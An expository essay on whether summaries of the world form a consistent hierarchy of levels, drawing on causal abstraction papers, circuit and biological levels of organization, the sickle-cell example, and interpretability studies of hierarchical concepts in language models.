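A street map and a map of the water mains can't be placed in a chain, because neither summarises the other. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) handle such cases in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* by letting several detailed models each describe a part of one coarser model. In their example, one model of a forest covers hunting by humans, berries, deer and squirrels, and another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The coarse model has humans, predators, deer and squirrels, so it adds wolves and eagles together as predators and the two kinds of deer together as deer.

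Schooltink and Zennaro tested this on simulated data by estimating how deer and squirrel numbers vary together. The estimate's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution was 0.34 with 2,000 samples from the first model, 0.77 with 4,000 from the second, and 0.22 with both datasets merged. They credit the improvement to the extra samples, but when the datasets were used separately, the larger one gave the worse estimate, so sample size can't be the whole explanation.

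Even perfectly consistent detailed models may not determine a unique joint model. Suppose one detailed model covers X and Y, another covers Y and Z, and each describes its two variables as independent fair coins. Both would be correct whether Z always equals X or all three variables are independent. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the joint model is unique if at least one detailed model constrains every causal link and every common cause. The construction crew doesn't have this problem because its maps show what is actually in each street, whereas the forest models give only probabilities.

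### Variables that are functions of one another

An agent that reasons at two levels needs the variables of both in one model. Causal graphs, which draw an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, don't handle this well. Let X be the detailed state of a gas, A its total energy, and B the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer that responds only to the energy. X determines A, so once X is known, A gives no further information about B. X also gives no further information about B once A is known, because B depends on the gas only through its energy. A graph that displays every independence can't connect two variables if a third screens them off from each other, so it has no arrow between A and B or between X and B. That leaves the thermometer unconnected to the gas. The same problem arises whenever a coarse variable screens off its own details, which is what makes it a good level of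 description.

Garrabrant and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, replace the graph with a set of independent factors and treat every variable, at whatever level, as a function of them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. For the gas, the factors could be the energy, the way the molecules share it, and the thermometer's noise:

| Variable | History |
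|---|---|
| A, the energy | energy |
| X, the detailed state | energy, sharing |
| B, the thermometer | energy, noise |

A and B are dependent because their histories overlap. Once A is known, X's history contains only the sharing and B's contains only the noise, so X and B are independent, as they should be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this rule, which treats variables as independent when their histories don't overlap, gives exactly the independences that hold whatever probabilities the factors have. It can therefore identify independences among variables at different levels, as the standard rule for causal graphs does for variables at one level.

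The agent still has to choose the factors. If x and y are independent fair bits and z is their XOR, any two of the three can serve as the factors, which is the same ambiguity as in Ruthenis's procedure. But if y were slightly biased, x and z would be dependent and could no longer both be factors.

### From fields to arithmetic

Wentworth's favourite ladder of levels comes from electronics:

| Level | What it describes | What it ignores |
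|---|---|---|
| Fields | Electric and magnetic fields at every point | |
| Lumped circuit | One voltage per wire, and components that relate voltage to current | Variation along a wire |
| Digital signal | Each wire as high or low | The exact voltage |
| Logic | Gates such as AND and XOR | Transistors inside a gate |
| Arithmetic | Numbers and sums | Individual carries |

The first step relies on scale separation. A one-megahertz signal has a wavelength of about 300 metres, so its voltage is practically the same everywhere on a ten-centimetre wire. At three gigahertz the wavelength is ten centimetres, so the voltage varies along the wire and no single value describes it.

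The step to digital signals works differently. Under the TTL standard for five-volt chips, a gate must output at most 0.4 volts for "low" and at least 2.4 volts for "high", but the next gate must accept anything up to 0.8 volts as low and anything above 2.0 volts as high. Suppose every wire picks up as much as 0.3 volts of interference. A low signal then reaches the next gate at 0.7 volts or less. That gate treats it as low and outputs a new signal within the output limits, so the interference doesn't accumulate from gate to gate. If the gates passed their input voltages along instead, ten wires could add three volts of error, enough to turn a low signal into a high one.

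Restoration also stops errors from adding up between levels. If the lumped model predicts 0.2 volts on a wire when the true value is 0.3, the digital level is still right, since both count as low. The logic and arithmetic levels are exact functions of the digital one, so they add no error. Nearly all the error at the higher levels comes from the chance that a voltage falls outside its band.

That chance depends steeply on the noise. If the interference has a standard deviation of 0.05 volts, a low signal at the 0.4-volt limit reaches 0.8 volts only with a deviation of eight standard deviations, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.1 volts, the probability rises to about 3 in 100,000, and a chain of 1,000 such gates has a 3 per cent chance of at least one signal leaving its band.

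Fewer interventions have counterparts at higher levels. Grounding a wire sets a bit to 0, but holding it at 1.4 volts has no counterpart at the digital level. Adding 3 and 1 in binary (11 + 01) produces a carry from the right-hand column, and grounding the wire that holds this carry makes the circuit output 2 instead of 4. A logic-level model predicts this correctly, but a model that contains only the two numbers and their sum can't represent the intervention.

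Some natural systems restore their signals too. Each stretch of a nerve fibre regenerates the impulse at full strength, so it doesn't fade between the spine and the foot. When cells copy DNA, each position holds one of only four letters, and enzymes correct most mismatches, leaving roughly one error per billion letters. Both processes use energy to return a signal to one of a few standard states. A gas has no such states, so nothing pushes a slightly wrong temperature back to a correct one. Its temperature is reliable because the differences among huge numbers of molecules average out. Weather amplifies small errors. Where nothing restores the variables, an agent can rely only on the additive bound and has to keep the error of every link small.

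### A test on ten simulated systems

Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty ways of scoring whether a high-level explanation is valid. They built ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a fruit-fly gene network, a small neural network, a transistor circuit and the MOS 6502 processor. For each system, they made invalid versions of the explanation by breaking its model, its map or the conditions under which it holds. A scoring method counted as good if, after rescaling, it gave valid explanations at most 0.10 and invalid ones at least 0.15.

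Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, samples interventions at random and averages the difference between the two routes. It also disturbs detailed variables that the explanation leaves out, to check that they are irrelevant. The other measures include how well the explanation fits observed outputs, how strongly outputs respond to inputs, and how much information the explanation preserves.

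Six further experiments tested explanations with errors that are hard to see from observation. In one, the true system doubles x to get m and adds 3 to get z. The false explanation triples x to get m and computes z as ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so telling them apart requires setting or inspecting m. In another, y normally copies m, but a hidden backup path also switches y on whenever two supposedly irrelevant bits differ. Causal abstraction error was the only measure that detected all six errors. Versions of this measure that didn't disturb the omitted variables missed the backup path and a hidden cause in the predator–prey system. Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure common in research on neural networks, detected only two.

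About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the invalid explanations, but rare errors required more. When an explanation of the neural network was wrong only if the first item in a list was the smallest, a 95 per cent chance of detecting the error required roughly 2.5 interventions per item in the list.

In the simulated gas of 128 particles, the score shows where a level stops working. At low density, the ideal gas law predicted pressure from volume and temperature with an error of 0.023. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of molecules, had an error of 0.014. The ideal gas law did slightly better at predicting volume or temperature from the other two variables. The van der Waals equation stayed accurate at higher densities than the ideal gas law did, but at more than nine times the original density both had errors close to 1.

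The benchmark is a weaker test of hierarchies than its range of systems suggests. Méloux and colleagues modelled the 6502 processor at three levels (transistors, gates and instructions), but they compared the same registers at every level, so there was almost nothing to summarise. The gas simulator output pressure, volume and temperature directly. At most two of the ten systems had any omitted variables to disturb, so most of the evidence for the part of the measure that involves disturbing them comes from the six small experiments.

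### Where the maps come from

All these composition theorems assume that the models and maps are already given. The causal abstraction error also evaluates a given map rather than finding one. Méloux and colleagues warn that a map can pass because it is complicated enough to fit a bad explanation, and that their safeguards reduce this risk but don't remove it.

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, also object that earlier definitions can be used to check a pair of models but don't help someone who has only data. Their method learns a coarse causal model from limited data, given some causal assumptions and a grouping of the detailed variables and their values. For example, a nutritionist could combine carbohydrate, fat and protein into calories with the formula 4C + 9F + 4P. This treats nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat as interchangeable, which is safe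 only if the nutrients affect the outcome solely through calories. Another version of the method learns how to represent each variable, which reduces the need to specify the groups in advance.

Natural latents are supposed to supply the missing maps, but their definition uses only the probabilities that hold when nobody intervenes. Suppose a hundred accurate barometers hang in one town. The air pressure is very nearly a natural latent over their needles, since any needle reveals it and the needles are independent given the pressure. An agent that knows only the needles and the weather could model this latent as a cause of storms, or model both as effects of a common cause. Both models fit the observations. But if the agent computes the latent from the needles, turning all hundred by hand changes the latent, and then the first model predicts a storm and the second doesn't. Nothing in the definition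 of a natural latent favours the second model.

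## Molecules, cells, organisms and societies put to the test

Science textbooks describe levels of organization, with molecules near the bottom, then cells, organisms and societies. People relied on these levels long before anyone defined a natural latent, so they are a good test of whether real summaries form a consistent hierarchy.

### Six levels and two watchmakers

The best-known version, in Oppenheim and Putnam's *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), lists elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Oppenheim and Putnam hoped that science could explain the things on each level by the laws of their parts, one level at a time. They considered it hopeless to derive a person's behaviour directly from elementary particles, but a chain of these explanations would make that unnecessary.

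Oppenheim and Putnam's "Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis" sets six conditions for a hierarchy of levels. There must be several levels, a finite number of them, and a single lowest one. Everything above the lowest level must divide completely into things on the next level down, and nothing may have a part on a higher level. The levels must also be natural by the standards of current science.

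The last condition matters a great deal. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, imagines pairing up particles, then pairing the pairs, and so on. These groups would meet the other five conditions, but hardly any of them would behave as a unit. An embryo grows from two cells to four and then eight, but its cells soon divide at different times and some die, so the number of cells in an adult is no more likely to be near a power of two than chance would predict.

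Oppenheim and Putnam also gave each level its own list of properties, to rule out sham explanations such as saying that water is transparent because each of its atoms has the property of belonging to a transparent substance. They noticed that a man and the phone booth he is standing in, taken together, belong to no level, since the man is a living thing and the booth is a lump of molecules. They thought this was harmless because a theory of living things and a theory of molecules would together cover the pair.

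In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a reason to expect levels. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches with 1,000 parts. Each time they add a part, there is a 1% chance that the phone rings, and answering it makes the unfinished assembly fall apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so a call can undo hundreds of steps. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so a call ruins only the unit he is working on.

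Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. According to reading questions from MIT, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch pointed out that this is about twice the correct figure. Completing n steps in a row without an interruption takes an average of (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 attempted steps, which is about 2.3 million for Tempus. Hora needs about 10.6 for each of 111 units, or about 1,170 in total, so the true ratio is about 2,000.

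The watchmaker story explains why complicated things that evolve gradually tend to have stable parts, but not why the parts of different things should line up. A third watchmaker who used units of eight or twelve parts would do almost as well as Hora, but his units wouldn't match Hora's.

Simon's other idea, near-decomposability, is more useful for stacking. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts affect each other only weakly. Simon's example is a building whose rooms have thick walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. In the short run, each room warms or cools almost independently of the others. In the long run, the rooms affect each other, but only through their average temperatures, because the temperatures of the cubicles within each room have evened out by then. A room's average therefore screens off its cubicles from the other rooms, as a stack of natural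 latents requires.

### Sorting the parts of an elephant

Even if every system had such parts, they might not form a single hierarchy for the whole world. Potochnik argues in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* that composition, size and speed order things differently. A sodium ion can be part of an elephant's liver or float freely in salt water. If its level depends on what it is part of, identical ions are on different levels, and an ion can change level by moving. Elephants have organs between the whole body and its cells, but many multicellular organisms don't, so the number of levels varies, as it does in Ruthenis's construction.

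Size and speed also don't always give the same ordering. Large things usually change more slowly than small ones, but a solder joint in an old water pipe deforms over many years, while the whole network can fail suddenly once enough joints have weakened. Potochnik concludes that composition can show how the parts of one thing nest, but not how they compare with the parts of another.

The philosopher Markus Eronen has proposed replacing levels with better-defined notions such as scale. Things can be placed on a scale just by measuring them, without deciding where one level ends and the next begins. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) points out that cells vary so much in size that no size range could replace the idea of a cellular level.

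Carl Craver and William Bechtel keep levels but confine them to particular mechanisms. In their account, a mechanism's working parts are on a lower level than the mechanism itself. A rat's spatial memory, for example, involves four levels, since the memory depends on a map in the hippocampus, the map depends on changes in the connections between cells, and those changes depend on receptor molecules. But we can't ask whether a receptor's binding site is on the same level as a transport protein elsewhere in the cell, because neither is part of the other and they don't belong to the same smaller mechanism. Eronen adds that identical molecules within one mechanism can be on different levels.

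The lack of a single hierarchy matters less to an agent than to a philosopher who wants one. Someone trying to repair a rat's memory needs to know what each part contributes, but doesn't need to rank unrelated parts. In *Levels*, Craver (2015) accepts that science uses many legitimate kinds of levels that are only indirectly connected.

Wimsatt thinks levels are real but break down as systems become more complex. In simpler systems, they are the sizes at which behaviour is most regular and predictable, much like the plateaus where information persists for a while. Describing organisms also requires what Wimsatt calls perspectives, such as anatomy, physiology and genetics. Each perspective divides the body in its own way and covers several levels. It makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features consist of physiological processes or the other way round.

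The perspectives may still agree about the smallest parts and the whole organism, and be impossible to rank only in between. Similarly, regrouping the observables can change the middle of a stack of exact natural latents but not the top. Wimsatt uses the term "causal thicket" for cases where even the boundaries between perspectives break down, and he thinks much of psychology and social science fits this description.

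His test for whether something is real also resembles redundancy. We should trust an object more if we can detect it in several independent ways. Biologists once thought they had found a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, because it appeared under several methods of preparing the cells. Later work showed that the preparation was folding the cell membrane. An agent that took the images as its observables could have found a good latent in them and mistaken it for a part of the living cell.

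### Levels without parts

*Levels* (List, 2019) avoids many of these problems by defining levels in terms of facts instead of objects. One level is higher than another if the lower-level facts fix the higher-level ones. For example, the state of every molecule in a flask of water fixes the state of the water as a whole. List doesn't have to decide which level a sodium ion is on, because facts about it can appear at several.

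List defines a system of levels as consisting of the levels and the maps between them. If one map leads from physics to chemistry and another from chemistry to biology, the system must also contain the combined map from physics to biology. The definition also allows at most one map between any two levels. Summarising physics directly as biology therefore gives the same result as going through chemistry, but only because the definition requires it.

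List's framework allows levels to branch, with Oppenheim and Putnam's single ladder as a special case. Biological and geological facts both depend on physical facts, but neither kind determines the other, so List places them on separate branches. This answers the objection that levels must form a single ladder, but the framework requires little for something to count as a level. A level that records only whether an elephant has an odd number of cells would qualify, because that depends entirely on facts about its cells, although it would be useless for predicting anything about the elephant.

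Another reply is that biologists never needed strict levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people now defend Oppenheim and Putnam's version, and scientists mostly use levels as a rough guide with known exceptions. Potochnik answers that people forget the exceptions. Simon's argument about evolution supports levels that began as independent forms of life, such as single cells. Yet Simon also counted tissues and organs as levels, and these form as a body develops and never lived on their own.

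### One changed base

Sickle-cell anaemia is a demanding test because a change to one base, or letter, of DNA has effects at every level up to the population. Wimsatt calls it the classic case of its kind and argues that such cases must be exceptions. Children's DNA differs from their parents' at thousands of places, so children could hardly resemble their parents if most small changes had large effects.

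The sickle-cell mutation replaces an A with a T in the gene for one of the protein chains in haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in red blood cells. As a result, the sixth amino acid in the chain is valine instead of glutamic acid. When the altered haemoglobin gives up its oxygen, it tends to form long fibres that make the cell stiff and sickle-shaped. Sickled cells block small blood vessels and break down early, causing pain, organ damage and anaemia. People who inherit two copies of the changed gene have sickle-cell disease. Carriers, who have one copy, are usually healthy and have some protection against severe malaria.

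The step from DNA to haemoglobin passes the screening-off test almost perfectly. Four different three-letter sequences of DNA code for valine. If the sixth amino acid is valine, the haemoglobin behaves almost the same whichever of the four the gene contains.

The step from haemoglobin to the cell depends on how we describe the cell. Shape alone isn't enough, because a cell with altered haemoglobin is usually round when full of oxygen but may sickle once the oxygen is gone. If we also described how stiff the cell becomes at each oxygen level, we would have little need to know about the molecules.

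How much a patient's DNA adds to a prediction based on their blood depends on how far ahead we want to predict. Suppose a transfusion replaces most of the patient's red cells. For the next few days, the state of the blood largely determines the risk of a blockage, and the patient's own DNA adds little to the prediction. But red cells live for about four months at most, and the patient's bone marrow keeps making new ones with the same gene, so within a few months the changed base helps predict the risk again.

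Heredity is a more serious problem. A bone marrow transplant can cure the disease by giving the patient a donor's blood-forming cells, but it doesn't alter the patient's eggs or sperm. If someone with two changed copies is cured and later has a child, the child will still inherit one of them, barring a new mutation. No description of the patient's blood or health, however detailed, screens off the base from the next generation, because the base is copied to the child without passing through haemoglobin, red cells or the patient's health.

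A simple description works again at the population level. Suppose that out of 10,000 newborns, 8,100 have no changed copy, 1,800 have one and 100 have two. Before they grow up, malaria kills a tenth of those with no changed copy, and sickle-cell disease kills nine-tenths of those with two. For simplicity, assume all those with one copy survive.

| Changed copies | Newborns | Adults |
|---|---|---|
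| None | 8,100 | 7,290 |
| One | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two | 100 | 10 |
| Share of all gene copies that are changed | 10% | 10% |

If the adults pair up without regard to this gene, the next generation of newborns will have the same proportions. We can predict the future frequency of the changed base from its current frequency and the survival rates, without knowing about valine or fibres. If malaria disappeared and every child without a changed copy survived, the frequency would fall to about 9.2 per cent in the next generation.

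However, this population-level variable summarises people's genes, not their health. If we knew only how many adults were healthy and how many were ill, we would estimate about a 1 per cent chance that a healthy couple's next child has the disease. If we also knew that both parents were carriers, the chance would be 25 per cent, and if we knew that either parent had no changed copy of the gene, it would be practically zero.

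We can repair the patient level by adding the gene to the description, as doctors do when they call someone a carrier. That word describes a whole person by a single base in their DNA. The same fact then appears in descriptions of the DNA, the patient and the population, so the levels no longer have the separate vocabularies that Oppenheim and Putnam wanted. In condensation, a latent is higher if it contributes to more observables, so the base could even be above the patient's health, because it also affects the patient's children.

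### Families, organisations and ideologies

The top level of Oppenheim and Putnam's hierarchy, social groups, includes many kinds of grouping. A reader commenting on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* suggested that an agent might have separate models that group people by family, organisation and ideology. All three groupings contain the same people, but families aren't made of organisations and ideologies aren't made of families. The reader thought a combined model was possible but wasteful for problems that need only one grouping.

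Sometimes even two of these models together aren't enough to answer a question about the third. Suppose Nina and Omar are one family, and Paul and Ruth are another. Nina works with Paul, and Omar works with Ruth. Nina and Ruth support one party, while Omar and Paul support its rival. On election day, one person in each family and one person in each workplace has flu. The two who are ill must be either Nina and Ruth or Omar and Paul, so one party loses both its votes. But we can't tell which party from the numbers for families and workplaces.

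An agent that tracks individuals can answer the question immediately. Each grouping is a valid summary of the same four people, but translating between groupings requires information that none of the totals contain.

### Getting by without one ladder

For most purposes, overlapping local levels would be enough. A doctor ordering a transfusion can think about red cells, and a counsellor advising the patient about having children can think about genes. Their descriptions have to refer to the same patient, but neither of them has to decide which description is at a higher level.

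A common set of parts also reduces the number of translations. If twenty summaries all describe the same people, the agent needs twenty translations, one between each summary and the individuals, instead of one for every pair of summaries. Every comparison must then go through the individuals, which is practical for a village but not for a country.

Without a single hierarchy of levels, the agent would also have less guidance about where to look when a model fails, because it couldn't simply go down a level. If illness in a town rises unexpectedly, for example, the explanation might involve households, workplaces or an inherited gene, with no fixed order for checking them.

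In a strict hierarchy, molecules affect the patient only through cells, so an agent with a good enough model of the cells could discard information about the molecules. Heredity breaks this rule, so the agent could not always discard lower-level details and would have to remember the exceptions. This is manageable if the exceptions are few or weak. According to a later commentary on *The architecture of complexity*, Simon hoped this would be true of connections that cut across a hierarchy.

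Models built separately may not fit together even when they describe the same things. Another comment on MIRI's chapter quotes the RAND researcher Paul Davis, who studied how to combine military simulations. Davis called the idea of freely plugging complex models together "fatally flawed", because their components depend on unwritten assumptions about context. An agent with many local models would need to record when each one applies as well as how to translate it.

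The reader who proposed the three social groupings also saw an advantage for agents, which could keep each goal in the model where they first defined it and add new models alongside. Someone who cares about families could then learn about organisations without redefining what a family is. But they would still have to find out who works at a factory to decide whether closing it would hurt those families.

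## Nested concepts in trained neural networks

Scientists chose the textbook levels, so those levels may reflect human habits as much as the world. Trained neural networks are another kind of learner to compare with people. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that very different learners will find roughly the same concepts. If the levels are natural too, a network that learns "dog" and "animal" should also learn that dogs are animals, and separate networks should nest their concepts in the same way.

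The evidence that trained networks hold both general and specific concepts is much stronger than the evidence that they relate those concepts consistently. A network could do the first without the second. Nearly all of the evidence concerns kinds (dogs are animals) rather than parts and wholes (cells make up dogs).

### Dictionaries of different sizes

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, its activations. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to translate the list into a more readable one. Its encoder turns the activations x into a usually much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero entry:

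x̂ = Wf + b.

A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activation vector x with x̂, a weighted sum of entries from a learned dictionary. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂, plus a penalty for using many entries at once. The entries are called features, and many of them respond to something people can name. The researcher chooses how many features the dictionary has. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematical text where a larger one has several, each for a different branch of mathematics. This pattern, called feature splitting, looks like a hierarchy.

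*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether any dictionary gives a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The study compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B, both small models by current standards.

Copying a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one lowers the error if the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and raises it if the two dictionaries overlap. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The larger dictionary therefore covers things the smaller one misses, rather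 than only representing the same things more finely.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder, with only 2,304 features, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It broke each large-dictionary feature into about four parts on average. The parts of the Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

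This roughly tests whether summarising in two steps matches summarising in one, and the result is mixed. The parts closely resembled the features of a similarly sized dictionary learned directly from the activations, but they explained only 55 per cent of the variation among the large dictionary's directions. Einstein also falls under several headings that don't nest in each other, so even a perfect result would have given a partial order.

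Some feature splitting comes from the sparsity penalty rather than the data. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so they incur a smaller penalty. "Blue square" then looks like a lower-level concept, even if colour and shape are independent.

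### When "animal" leaves out dogs

The sparsity penalty can also damage a real hierarchy. Every dog is an animal, so a dictionary with a feature for each activates both whenever the text mentions a dog. Training can reduce this to one active feature by adding the animal direction to the dog feature and leaving the animal feature inactive. The animal feature then responds to every animal except dogs.

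*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) called this "feature absorption" and measured it using the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only a fixed number of features. Allowing two features instead of one clearly improved the classifier for words starting with L but made little difference for N, which suggests that the concept had split for L. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once.

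An agent that used these features as its concepts would conclude that dogs aren't animals. Omitting "animal" when "dog" is present doesn't improve condensation's score, because the score counts bits rather than active features, and "animal" adds no bits once "dog" is known.

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, introduced in 2025, are designed to learn features at several levels of detail at once. The features are divided into ordered blocks, and training also measures how well the first block reconstructs the activations on its own, then the first two blocks together, and so on. If an "animal" feature in the first block doesn't activate for dogs, that block makes a large error on every dog, which removes much of the incentive for absorption. But the researcher chooses the number and size of the blocks, so their nesting can't by itself show that the network's concepts come in levels.

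### Perpendicular refinements

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived what a hierarchy should look like inside a language model. The model gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(ℓ·g(y)), where ℓ is a vector for the text so far and g(y) is a vector for the word. Adding a multiple α of an "animal" vector to ℓ changes the log-odds between two words by

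α ℓ_animal · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

A pure "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without changing whether "dog" is likelier than "parrot". All animal words must therefore have the same product with it. If such vectors exist, Park and colleagues prove that

ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal),

where ⊥ means "is perpendicular to". The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement, and "dog" adds a further refinement perpendicular to both. Someone could then change which mammal the text is about without disturbing the broader categories.

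"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tests whether Gemma 2B and LLaMA-3-8B represent categories as vectors, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. For each category, a vector was fitted to 70 per cent of the words and tested on the rest. On a scale where 1 means membership, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. Randomly shuffling the word vectors lowered the held-out words' average to about 0. This is good evidence that the models hold general concepts, since the category vectors also work for words not used to fit them.

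The right angles are much weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) reran the analysis with five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same geometry. The geometry also appeared when random numbers replaced the trained word vectors. "Joy" words were roughly perpendicular to "sadness" words, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

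Part of the explanation is a preprocessing step called whitening, which makes the word vectors as nearly perpendicular as possible. High dimension also contributes, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,048-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.02. Suppose three word vectors a, b and c are exactly perpendicular and have length 1, and a made-up category contains all three words while its subcategory contains only the first. The category's vector is (a + b + c)/3, and its product with a is 1/3, the same as its product with itself. The difference between the subcategory's vector and the category's vector is therefore perpendicular to the category's vector, whatever the words mean. (The original post omits the division by three, without which the two are not perpendicular.) In such a case, the right angle shows only that one list of words contains the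 other, which the researcher already knew.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the geometry. The tendency of two words to appear near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the WordNet hierarchy. They prove that if this tendency depends only on distance and the hierarchy is a regular binary tree, the main directions of variation separate large branches first and then smaller ones.

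In their example, "organism" divides into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. In their fitted curve, each step in the tree reduces the association to about 29 per cent of its previous value. The direction that separates plants from animals then has a strength (eigenvalue) of about 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the direction that separates flowers from trees. The first is stronger because it draws on six words rather than two.

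Word2vec, an older method that makes word vectors from co-occurrence, showed this pattern across many samples of fifteen words from WordNet, and so did Gemma 2B's output vectors. Nava and Wyart's model also uses only co-occurrence, and it produces refinements that are nearly perpendicular to their parents. A language model might still use the geometry, but it doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to acquire it.

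### Nearness without direction

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because definitions determine which concepts include others. Every tree is a graph, so a text about trees is also about graphs, but a text about graphs usually isn't about trees. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) looked for this asymmetry in four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each concept vector was the average activation on texts about that concept, minus the average over all concepts.

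The vectors reflected how close two concepts are. In one model, texts about a concept scored 0.42 on a more general concept three steps away and 0.26 on one five steps away, on a scale where a concept's own texts score 1. Simple word counts reflected closeness at least as well. The vectors didn't show which concept was more general. Across 520 pairs, the texts about the specific concept had the higher relative score in 54 to 59 per cent of cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

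Gangloff also didn't find the right angles that Park and colleagues reported. This would be expected if the angles come from nested word lists, because Gangloff gave each concept its own separate set of texts.

The models represent the inclusion of one concept in another. Gangloff trained a classifier on the activations for statements such as "x is a tree" and tested it on concepts absent from its training. The hardest false statements were near misses, such as the claim that the rearrangements of three objects form an abelian group. They form a group, but not an abelian one, because the order of two rearrangements matters. The classifier ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85 per cent of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 98 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter one. The same classifier trained on word counts did so at most 58 per cent of the time. A researcher who averages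 the wrong activations could therefore miss a hierarchy that the network has.

Many separate inclusions do not by themselves make a consistent set of levels. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) extend this analysis to names of several words, such as "Babe Ruth", by learning a map from a specific concept's activations to those of its parent, "baseball player". They distinguish recovering or changing the parent from the stronger test of whether the change fits the rest of the hierarchy. For example, a model edited to represent Babe Ruth as a violinist should also represent him as a musician, and no longer as someone who belonged to a team. This stronger test is much closer to the requirement that interventions match across levels.

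### Recovering a hidden tree

*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) gives a theorem about how easily a network could learn a hierarchy. It uses an artificial grammar with one hidden symbol at the top. This symbol expands into a short block of symbols on the level below, each of those expands in turn, and after L rounds the result is a string of tokens, which is all the learner sees. Each level has a vocabulary of v symbols, each symbol can expand in m ways, and no two symbols share an expansion.

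Two expansions of the same symbol are synonyms, since swapping them affects nothing else in the string. The hidden symbol screens off its block from everything outside, so synonyms give the same odds for the symbols in a neighbouring block. The learner can therefore work upwards:

1. For each block, estimate the odds of each symbol in a neighbouring block.
2. Group the blocks that give the same odds.
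3. Replace each block with the label of its group, and repeat on the shorter string.

Korchinski and colleagues prove that a learner that predicts its own labels recovers every hidden level below the top from about vm³ samples, apart from a logarithmic factor, however deep the tree is. Learning by predicting missing tokens, which is closer to how most language models train, needs about vm^(L+1). With ten symbols per level (v), eight expansions of each symbol (m) and six rounds of expansion (L), that is roughly 5,000 samples against 21 million, ignoring constant factors. Token prediction needs more because each unresolved choice of expansion between a token and a hidden symbol weakens their correlation and multiplies the samples needed by m. A learner that predicts its own labels avoids this growth because the symbols it relates are always the same short distance apart in the tree.

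In simulations, the number of samples grew as m^3.1 for a clustering program, m^2.9 for a network of stacked modules, and m^2.8 for data2vec. Data2vec is an existing method that trains a network to predict its own internal representations, and its design has no explicit levels.

Two learners that succeed will have the same levels, except for the names of the symbols. Errors needn't build up, because grouping turns noisy probabilities into an exact label, much as a logic gate restores a noisy voltage. But the hidden symbols aren't natural latents. Mediation holds, because a block is independent of the rest of the string given its symbol, but redundancy fails, because a neighbouring block gives only the probabilities of the symbol.

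The theorem assumes that the tree exists, with the same branching pattern in every string. It also assumes that the clustering program is given each block's boundaries and that each block determines its parent. These assumptions fix in advance which observables belong together, and some data, such as the four children from two homes, don't form a tree. The theorem shows that nested structure can be easy to learn where it exists, but not how much of the world has it.

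### Networks that read the same books

Even if separate networks agreed on a hierarchy, it might come from people. Humans wrote the text, took the photographs and chose what to record, mostly at the scale of everyday objects. They also built WordNet, which several of these tests use as the answer key. Nava and Wyart found that word counts alone can produce much of the geometry, which suggests one specific way this could happen.

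The text describes a real world, and "dog" and "animal" appear together partly because dogs are animals. But the text is far from a fair sample of that world. Beetles make up about a quarter of known animal species, yet people write much more about dogs. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures to the training data would test agreement over a wider range, although people also chose those instruments and what to point them at.

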